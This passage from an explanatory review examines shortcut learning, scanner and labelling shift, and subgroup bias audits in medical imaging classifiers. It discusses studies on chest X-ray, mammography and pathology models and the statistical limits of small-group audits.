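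A classifier can also use the hospital where an image was taken as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia models lost accuracy at other hospitals, also trained a network to identify the hospital system that had produced each X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the test with four public collections and also found strong signs of each source in the images.

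To test whether a pneumonia classifier uses this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in which hospital the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the total had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on new patients from the training hospitals but not in Indiana, because the classifier had learned to use the hospital as evidence of disease.

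### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then perfectly separates positive images from negative ones. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

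The researchers then made heat maps, which colour each part of an image by its contribution to the score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently also highlighted the edges of the image and the letter markers for the patient's left or right side. To check whether these markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests the networks used the patient's position.

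Simpler networks lost as much accuracy on external data, so complexity was not the cause. The researchers also trained networks on positive and negative X-rays all from around Valencia, but these too did well on internal data and poorly on external data. The negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, so the networks could still have learned shortcuts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves, using networks that each test for one kind. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate positive from negative images, sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. The method can find only the kinds of shortcut its networks were built to detect. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

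Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both internal and external data. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a classifier can gain accuracy at both by recognizing men. This makes a good result at an outside hospital weaker evidence that the classifier recognizes the disease itself.

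### Estimating the loss by shuffling pixels

A developer who has no outside data can still check for some shortcuts. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a method with four steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual and measure its AUC on held-out patients from the same source ($P_{\text{source}}$).
2. Shuffle the pixels within every image at random, with a new shuffle in each pass through the data. The anatomy disappears, but the image keeps the same number of dark and bright pixels.
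3. Train the same kind of network on the shuffled images with the original labels, and measure its AUC on shuffled held-out images ($P_{\text{shuffled}}$).
4. Subtract whatever the shuffled model achieved above chance:

$$P_{\text{est}} = P_{\text{source}} - (P_{\text{shuffled}} - 0.5)$$

Radiologists cannot read shuffled X-rays. If a network still scores above 0.5 on them, it must be using overall brightness and contrast, which depend heavily on the machine and its settings. The method assumes that this part of the accuracy will disappear at other sites.

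The researchers tried it on 13 datasets, which also included heart tracings (ECGs), lung sounds and discharge summaries. A selection of the results:

| Source → outside data | AUC at source | AUC, shuffled | Estimate | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston → Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford → Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public set → Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
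| Lung CT, diagnostic → radiotherapy planning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECG, Germany → Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the source AUC was 0.20 too high as a forecast, and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The estimate's average absolute error was slightly larger, about 0.05, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the first average. The estimate was closer than the source AUC in 8 of the 11 pairings. Where the real loss was small, as from Stanford to Boston, the correction made the forecast worse.

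The formula failed worst on ECGs. Ong Ly and colleagues tested each shuffled model on shuffled outside data, where a model that had learned only the shortcut should score 0.5. The average was 0.52, but the ECG model scored 0.60, so shuffling had left some real medical signal in the tracings, and the formula subtracted it as if it were part of the shortcut. The same can happen with images if a disease changes their overall brightness. The formula also assumes that the normal model relies on the shortcut as much as the shuffled model does, which may not be true when the disease is easy to see.

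The method can also miss shortcuts. A marker that sits in the left corner for sick patients and in the right corner for healthy ones leaves the pixel counts unchanged, so a shuffled model cannot detect it. For such cases, Ong Ly and colleagues suggest altering the images in another way instead of shuffling them, for example by blanking out the lungs in a pneumonia dataset.

They also found that pooling hospitals did not remove the problem. A model trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.73 at Stanford, and adding the NIH images to its training data lowered this to 0.69. The network may have learned to recognize each source and apply a separate shortcut to it, as in Zech and colleagues' experiment. Alternatively, two sources may be too few. Ong Ly and colleagues cite a COVID-19 model that was trained across 20 hospitals, kept an AUC above 0.92 and generalized well to independent sites.

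### Scanners and their software

The cleanest way to isolate the scanner is to scan the same thing twice. Patients can't have six mammograms for the sake of an experiment, but a glass slide can go through any number of machines. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, all from the Seoul company Lunit, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six commercial scanners. They then used five frozen pathology encoders, each with a small trained classifier, to predict whether the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen $m$ they divided the spread of the six scores, $\sigma_m$, by the size of their average, $\mu_m$, and averaged the result over all $M$ specimens:

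$$\text{CoV} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}$$

A classifier that ignored the scanner would have a CoV of 0. The five encoders had values from 0.32 to 0.45, so the scores for one piece of tissue typically varied by about a third or more of their average size. Only the scanner changed, so it must have caused the variation. It is less clear how many predictions changed from positive to negative, because the scores are raw outputs that can lie close to zero, and dividing by an average near zero makes even a small difference look large.

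The researchers reduced the variation without retraining the encoders by adding a small network after the encoder. They trained this network, partly on repeated scans of 54 specimens, to produce similar features for the same tissue on different scanners and different features for different tissues on the same scanner. CoV fell by 69% for the encoder Phikon but only 8% for Gigapath, and AUC rose slightly for all five encoders. Training on scans from two similar Leica scanners helped little, so a hospital would need access to several different scanners to copy this approach.

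Software upgrades at the breast screening service in north-east Scotland created something close to an experiment. Researchers ran an unchanged commercial AI program on three years of images from the service's five mammography machines, all the same model. Four of the machines received a software upgrade, on different dates. After each upgrade, the share of women the program would have recalled for further tests rose at that machine from between 8% and 13% a month to between 24% and 39%. A change in the women attending could hardly explain this, because the rises followed each machine's own upgrade date and the first radiologist to read the images recalled about as many women as before. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) write in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the upgrade altered the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the eye, so a clinician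 looking at them would have had little chance of noticing why the program's recalls had risen. Using separate thresholds for the old and new software reduced the program's overall recall rate to 13%, still more than twice the radiologist's.

Such changes are routine. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography systems and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its software. Hospitals had set the radiation dose on Siemens machines at between 80% and 150% of the standard level. One centre used image processing found on no other Siemens system in the audit.

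Differences between manufacturers can be larger still. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme and applied one threshold to all of them:

| Machine | Mammograms | Flagged | Sensitivity | Sensitivity with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 11,773 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
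| GE | 5,136 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5,764 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Radiologists found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machines than on the others, so a shortage of cancers does not explain the low figure for Philips. An executive of the vendor told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which would explain the gap. But each machine imaged different women, and the researchers could not rule out differences in positioning or image processing. The Philips scores were still about 10 points lower on a scale of 100 after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and medical history. The improvement from separate thresholds is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, and only 35 of the cancers came from Philips machines.

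Other programs have lost less accuracy with a change of machine. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, co-authored by the AI vendor, reports sensitivities between 77% and 80% on three makes of machine in Britain, with specificity close to 90% on all three. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* found almost the same AUC on two makes (0.93 and 0.92), but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90% on one and 82% on the other.

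The false positive rate can also shift because of the cancers used to set the threshold, not only because of the machine. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems using only invasive cancers or only in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and then applied those thresholds to a representative mix. The false positive rate ranged from 42% higher to 9% lower than expected.

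### Imitating another scanner

Few hospitals can rescan their patients, so some researchers alter existing images. The usual stress test brightens, blurs or sharpens an image and measures how much accuracy the classifier loses. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate a particular scanner or patient group more faithfully in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*.

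The researchers trained a generative model on images along with a record of each image's scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's sex. The model compresses an image into numbers that describe everything the record does not, such as the shape of the ribs. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers kept those numbers, changed "Philips" in the record to another manufacturer, and had the model rebuild the image. Ideally, the result is the image that the other manufacturer's scanner would have taken of the same patient. They then compared the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt images with its accuracy on the originals.

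To check the predictions, they trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one of two manufacturers, Philips and IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other. They chose real test images that matched the original ones in age and pneumonia rate. They compared 18 predicted changes with 18 real ones, from three network designs, three training runs of each and two directions. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of r = 0.93, where 1 would mean a perfect rising line. Sharpening, the best of the simple alterations, reached 0.30.

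The correlation of 0.93 overstates the method's precision. Accuracy fell when the classifiers moved to Philips images and rose when they moved to IDC images, so the 18 points form two groups. A method that predicts the direction for each group can get a high correlation even if it cannot tell which classifier in a group will do worst. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the results, was 0.49 (1 is the same order and 0 is no relation), against 0.13 for sharpening. The average error also differed between the two moves. For the move to Philips, it was 0.017 in average precision, a summary of PPV across thresholds, compared with 0.041 for the best simple alteration. For the move to IDC, blurring did as well as the method.

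| Change | r, counterfactual images | r, best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner (chest X-ray) | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Sex (chest X-ray) | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex together (chest X-ray) | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner (mammography) | 0.69 | lower than 0.69 |

When the task was grading breast density on mammograms, the method predicted the right direction of change in 96% of cases but underestimated the loss, especially on one older GE machine. It also needs images from the new scanner to train the generative model, but those images don't need diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use it to compare classifiers before buying one, if someone has already collected enough images from its type of machine. Because Stammel and colleagues matched the real test images on age and disease rate, their results do not show how well the method predicts the effect of moving to a hospital where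 those differ too.

### Disagreement over what counts as disease

Labelling shift can also make accuracy appear to fall. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 patients and agrees completely with the radiologists who labelled its training data. At a second hospital, radiologists look at the same 1,000 images and count only the 60 definite cases among those 100 as disease. The classifier now has 40 false positives, and its PPV drops from 100% to 60%. If the second hospital instead counts all 100 plus 40 borderline cases, sensitivity drops from 100% to 71%.

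Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the images and changing the labels. DeGrave and colleagues did this because their two sources of COVID-19 cases had different labelling standards. Images in journal articles tend to show visible disease, whereas the Valencian patients counted as positive if a laboratory test was positive, even if their lungs looked normal. They relabelled the Valencian X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap between internal and external performance persisted, so this difference in labelling could not be its main cause.

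Most studies lack such a check. Zech and colleagues, for example, did not relabel their X-rays to a common standard, although different programs had produced the labels for Mount Sinai and NIH. The COVID-19 result in Ong Ly and colleagues' table has the same problem. The negative images in the public dataset were normal X-rays, while those in Toronto came from anyone who tested negative for COVID-19, which could include people with other lung diseases. Part of the fall from 0.99 to 0.64 may therefore reflect a harder task. The formula attributes the whole fall to shortcuts, so its close estimate of 0.68 could be partly luck.

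### What heat maps and interventions can establish

A heat map shows which part of an image contributed to a score. It works best for shortcuts that occupy one spot, such as a letter in the corner, and even then it only suggests a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, so no single region stands out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes brain-scan classifiers for Alzheimer's disease that used signs of a patient's sex and race that people could not see. A highlighted lung is also ambiguous, because the network may be responding to the disease or to the way the scanner renders lung tissue.

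Experiments that change the image give stronger evidence. DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap showed that the letters affected the score, and the random patches showed that the editing itself was not the cause. But the swap did not show how much of the accuracy loss at the new hospital came from the letters. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) objects that such work also does not show which part of a network carries the shortcut or whether removing that part would help. It traces the reading of corner text to one attention head, a small component that determines which areas of the image the network combines.

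In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) tested whether removing part of a classifier could undo the effect of a misleading cue. Their classifier uses a frozen encoder and computes each score as an exact sum of a few parts, which they call axes. They trained it on skin images with a green dot drawn on 90% of the melanomas and 5% of the other lesions, then tested it on images with the dot on the other lesions instead. Accuracy was 58.1%. Deleting the axis that carried most of the dot's influence raised accuracy to 78.0%, while deleting one of the other axes instead lowered it slightly on average. A classifier trained without the dot scored 84.9%, so the deletion recovered most of the loss.

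Real shortcuts are harder to test because nobody planted them. Huang and colleagues searched for axes that tracked how an image was made and found five possible shortcuts. Further tests ruled out several, including the rotation of chest X-rays and the crowding of cells on a slide, so the presence of such information in a network does not prove that it affects the diagnosis. The direction of the X-ray beam remained a possible shortcut. The classifier's AUC was 0.88 when the direction fitted the usual pattern for the disease and 0.66 when it did not. However, hospitals take bedside X-rays from the front mainly because those patients are too ill to stand, so the two groups differ in more than beam direction. Separating the effect of beam direction from that of illness would require X-rays of the same patients from both directions, which would expose them to more radiation.

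## Audits of patient subgroups

The accuracy losses described so far are averages, and a model with a good average can still perform poorly on one kind of patient. The fracture device RBfracture, for example, did well overall at all three test hospitals but missed many hand and wrist fractures at one of them. An unreliable region is a group of similar cases in which a model errs far more often than it does on average. Clinicians who know about such a region can compensate for it, for example by reading every hand X-ray themselves.

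Small regions barely affect the overall figure. Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share $w_g$ of the diseased patients:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{sensitivity}_g$$

If a classifier finds 50% of cases in a subgroup that makes up 5% of diseased patients, and 95% of cases in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still almost 93%.

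### Groups that hospitals record

The simplest audit splits the test results by attributes in the patient's record. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this for a classifier that detects cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They trained and tested it on CheXpert Plus, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Some of their results:

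| Group | Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22,281 | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| Aged up to 60 | 10,032 | 91% | 51% | 95% |
| Aged over 60 | 12,229 | 84% | 45% | 92% |
| White patients | 12,635 | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| X-ray taken from behind | 2,960 | 89% | 59% | 93% |
| X-ray taken from the front | 16,032 | 87% | 46% | 94% |

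Which group fares worst depends on the measure. The classifier was less accurate for Black patients than for white patients and raised more false alarms for them, but it missed fewer of their enlarged hearts. Auditors therefore need to decide beforehand which error would do more harm.

Hospitals usually have to audit patient subgroups themselves. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices on the US market in which fewer than 19% came with results by age group and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. Sometimes the remedy for poor results in a subgroup is as simple as setting new thresholds. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, this improved the performance of a commercial product developed for adults on children, especially younger ones, although the sample contained few children with disease.

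### Groups that nobody labelled

Patient records do not identify every group that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognized subsets of cases (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and carry different risks, and a classifier may perform poorly on some of them without anyone noticing.

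Their clearest example is pneumothorax, where a classifier can use a chest drain as a shortcut. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a classifier trained on the NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain. The researchers then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax case in the test set. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Patients with a drain made up 80% of the cases, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated.

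Hip fractures show the same problem on a smaller scale. A network from Adelaide detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle. The subtle fractures were 6% of the total but accounted for about 4 of the roughly 12 misses. Human review may not catch many of these misses, because doctors also tend to overlook subtle fractures.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the hip fracture groups by deciding in advance which subtypes to label. This method gives exact figures, but only for subtypes the experts think of. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* proposes such categories for mammography, including images in which the breast is badly positioned. Reviewing errors, which revealed the problem with drains, requires no list of subtypes, but a reviewer can easily overlook a rare pattern.

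### Automated searches for weak groups

Software can look for weak groups by sorting images according to their features. A basic search has four steps:

1. Run the frozen classifier on labelled test images and save the feature vector of each one.
2. Sort the vectors into $k$ clusters, so that each image belongs to the cluster whose average vector is nearest. This is the k-means algorithm.
3. Compare the error rates of the clusters.
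4. Look at the images in the worst cluster to see what they have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran this search separately on the images with each label, using two to five clusters. For pneumothorax, chest drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a reviewer would probably have noticed. The search failed on a set of bone X-rays. The researchers already knew that the classifier did very well on images with metal implants, but implants were about as common in the high-error cluster (29%) as in the low-error one (26%). The search works only if the hidden group forms its own cluster in the feature vectors.

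Bissoto and colleagues applied a more elaborate search to their cardiomegaly classifier, combining its predictions with feature vectors from a general-purpose model with no medical training. This produced 15 groups of between 223 and 4,354 images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across the groups from the records. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89% but sensitivity was only 10%. Few of these patients had an enlarged heart, so the classifier could miss nearly all of those who did and still be right about most of the group.

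The worst group mainly reflects the classifier's PPV on the whole test set. In this group, the classifier had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so it called almost every image positive. The search used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, so it could have formed this one by collecting positive predictions. About 61% of the group's images did show cardiomegaly, and the figures for the whole test set imply that somewhat under 60% of all positive predictions were correct. This was also the only one of the 15 groups whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

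Some of the groups could not be explained from the records. Two groups, both with many tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, and none of the more than 80 recorded attributes accounted for the difference. A hospital could still use such a group for deferral, because software can assign a new image to its nearest cluster even if nobody knows what the cluster represents.

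*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also objects that a search of a network's features may miss failures that depend on how the image was made, because training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation such as differences between scanners. However, the Lunit experiment with six scanners showed that networks do not fully learn to ignore these differences.

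### Error gaps and encoded demographics

Neural networks can detect information about a patient in a medical image that a radiologist cannot see. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that networks could identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, while body mass index alone predicted it poorly (AUC 0.55). In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether disease classifiers encode such information and whether the error rates of those that do differ more between patient groups.

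"The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization" (Yang et al., 2024) evaluates 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The models cover every combination of four tasks (detecting cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pneumothorax or the absence of any finding), four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starts. For each model, the study compares the rate of underdiagnosis, meaning how often the model called ill patients healthy, between two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

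One study measured how much a model encoded about a demographic attribute by freezing its feature extractor and training a new final layer to predict the attribute instead of the disease. Models whose features predicted the attribute better also tended to have larger error gaps between patient subgroups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognizing X-rays without findings, and 0.59 for sex in detecting pneumothorax.

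These correlations do not prove that the models used age or sex as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Disease may also be harder to see in older patients, in which case the gap would remain even if the model did not encode age.

Several training methods reduced the gaps at the source. One of them, DANN, trains the classifier against a second network that predicts the patient attribute, such as age, from the classifier's features. Such methods could close a 20-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed cardiomegaly while keeping a similar AUC. But for recognizing X-rays without findings, models with smaller error gaps had larger calibration gaps between groups (a correlation of −0.85 for age). A deferral rule based on confidence would then treat equally reliable predictions differently in different groups.

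Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections, from Stanford, two NIH-related sources, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on these collections. Fairness was less predictable. The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, where models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

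The reason is that a new hospital can affect the groups unequally. If $L(g)$ is the error rate in group $g$ and $\Delta L(g)$ is its change from source to target, then

$$L_{\text{target}}(g_1) - L_{\text{target}}(g_2) = \bigl[L_{\text{source}}(g_1) - L_{\text{source}}(g_2)\bigr] + \bigl[\Delta L(g_1) - \Delta L(g_2)\bigr]$$

One model trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at nearly the same rate there, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that an audit at Stanford could not have revealed.

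If a developer has only source data, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model that encodes the least about the attribute. Over 42 combinations of target, task and attribute, this led to smaller gaps at the target than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the source. The study is limited for hospitals with a frozen product because the researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset, which many hospitals do not do, and because only one of the five outside collections recorded race.

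In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. Few hospitals have enough. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tried a less demanding approach, training models on rotated, stretched and otherwise distorted X-rays. This reduced differences in error rate by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each difference remained.

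### A vision-language model and three radiologists

Whether a model's accuracy gaps between patient subgroups matter for oversight depends partly on whether radiologists have the same gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the gaps of one model, CheXzero, with those of radiologists. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels, and answers text prompts about an image. The comparison used 666 X-rays from Stanford that three board-certified radiologists had also diagnosed, with other radiologists' labels as the reference.

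CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, but its underdiagnosis gaps were larger than theirs for sex, age, race, and sex combined with race. The researchers report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶ for these differences, which is implausible for 666 images. These values probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent data.

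The groups were very small. In the full Stanford collection, about 5% of the images show Black patients and 2.6% show Black women. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 36 images of Black patients and 17 of Black women, and only images of patients with the disease count towards underdiagnosis. Averaging the three radiologists' readings also evens out some of their chance errors, an advantage CheXzero did not have. The direction of the result is plausible, but these images are not enough to establish the size of the racial gap.

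Tests on much larger image sets support the finding that CheXzero's performance differs between patient subgroups. Among women in MIMIC-CXR, the share of ill patients it classified as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18–40 and those over 80. Each group had more than 25,000 images. The test did not include radiologists' readings for comparison.

The researchers also asked three radiologists to guess the sex, age and race of patients from 480 Boston X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's frozen features reached an AUC of 0.78 for identifying Black patients and 0.94 for patients aged 18–40. If the model uses such information in a diagnosis, a radiologist who checks the image has little chance of noticing.

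### The underdiagnosis dispute

Much of this work follows a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained classifiers on the Boston, Stanford and NIH collections, separately and together, using 707,626 images in total. In the Boston data, the models more often classified ill patients as healthy if the patients were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. Error rates were often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates of this error, but the estimate for the over-80s used only 37 images.

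Groups with more underdiagnosis also had less overdiagnosis, meaning the models less often called healthy patients ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have raised both error rates, so the models must be selectively labelling patients in these groups as healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, the doctor who could correct the model's error would see the missed patients last.

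Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the same pattern can arise when a model ranks every group equally well. It is enough for the scores of one group to be higher overall. Suppose the scores of healthy and diseased patients each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1:

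| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of healthy patients | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score of diseased patients | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diseased patients missed | 16% | 7% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 31% |

The classifier misses more disease in Group A and raises fewer false alarms, as in the underdiagnosis study. Differences in age and disease rates can shift scores in this way. Among women over 40 at Stanford, 7% to 9% of the X-rays showed no finding, depending on race. Among younger women, the figure was 14% or 15% for white and Asian patients and 21% for Black patients.

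Bernhardt and colleagues also objected that the test labels could contain the bias under study. Suppose 100 patients from a neglected group are ill, but their doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy. A model that recognizes all 100 as ill would appear to make 20 errors, while a model that copied the doctors' mistakes would appear perfect. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned that their own labels might have this bias. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022) argued separately that other differences between the groups could explain the gaps.

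Later evidence supports the argument about thresholds. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, reproduced the racial gap in errors on Boston data and found no significant difference in AUC. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on nine frozen encoders. None had a significant racial difference in AUC within either the Boston or the Stanford hospital. The false-alarm rate differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford, with median gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. When the researchers pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 classifiers showed a significant racial difference in AUC, probably because the hospitals differed in both their patients and their racial mix.

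The AUC result does not prove that the models rank all groups equally well. In Boston, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, but a typical test could detect only differences above about 0.082. The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by age for 64 of the 117 classifiers, so a new threshold would not be enough for age.

Errors caused by the threshold can still harm patients. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers detected a median of 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in white patients. If the threshold is responsible, a hospital can keep the model and adjust the threshold for the affected group. Retraining may not help, since encoders pretrained on racially balanced data had about the same gaps as the others. However, Lotfinia and colleagues did not test new thresholds, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object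 to setting them by race. People describe their own race inconsistently, small groups give unreliable thresholds, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds.

Lotter (2024) offers a way around some of these objections. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by using separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from behind. A hospital can do this without knowing anyone's race. But the direction of the beam is also linked to illness, and *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found common diagnoses more often on X-rays taken from the front. The direction also explains only part of the gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, the racial difference in false alarms was significant in 114 of the 117 classifiers. It remained significant in 102 when they compared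 patients with the same hospital and beam direction.

If biased labels are the cause, neither kind of threshold will help, and the images need new labels. A hospital that suspects this problem could have experts reread a sample from each group, or check the diagnoses against CT scans or later outcomes.

### Why small groups are hard to audit

Suppose a hospital has 20 diseased patients from some group, and the classifier flags 16 of them. The observed sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could be quite different. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use in their auditing software. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ patients, with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, it is

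$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a classifier detects 16 of the 20 diseased patients in a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 58% to 92%, so it could miss anywhere from about one in twelve diseased patients to two in five. With 200 diseased patients and the same observed sensitivity, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%.

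Finding even 20 diseased patients from one subgroup can take a long time. If the subgroup makes up 5% of all patients and 2% of its members have the disease, the hospital needs about 20,000 patients to find those 20. Combining attributes makes the subgroups smaller still. Two sexes, four age bands and four racial categories give 32 subgroups.

Published audits sometimes understate this uncertainty. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues also tested CheXzero on Spanish X-rays and reported that underdiagnosis of multiple lung nodules differed by 24.1 points between women and men, with an interval from 22.5 to 26.0. The data included only 102 cases of multiple nodules. If these were split evenly between the sexes, the interval should extend roughly 18 points on either side of the estimate.

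Repeated images of the same patient cause a similar problem, because the classifier's predictions for them tend to be right or wrong together. The Boston test set used by Lotfinia and colleagues had about four images per patient. They shuffled the recorded races among patients at random, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in false alarms 52% of the time, while one that kept each patient's images together did so 5% of the time, as expected.

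Calibration is even harder to compare. Expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be higher in small samples, because chance creates gaps between accuracy and confidence in each bin of cases, and the formula uses the absolute value of each gap. A model can therefore appear worse calibrated for a minority than for the majority even if it is equally well calibrated for both. Sutariya and Petersen provide a measure that corrects for this bias.

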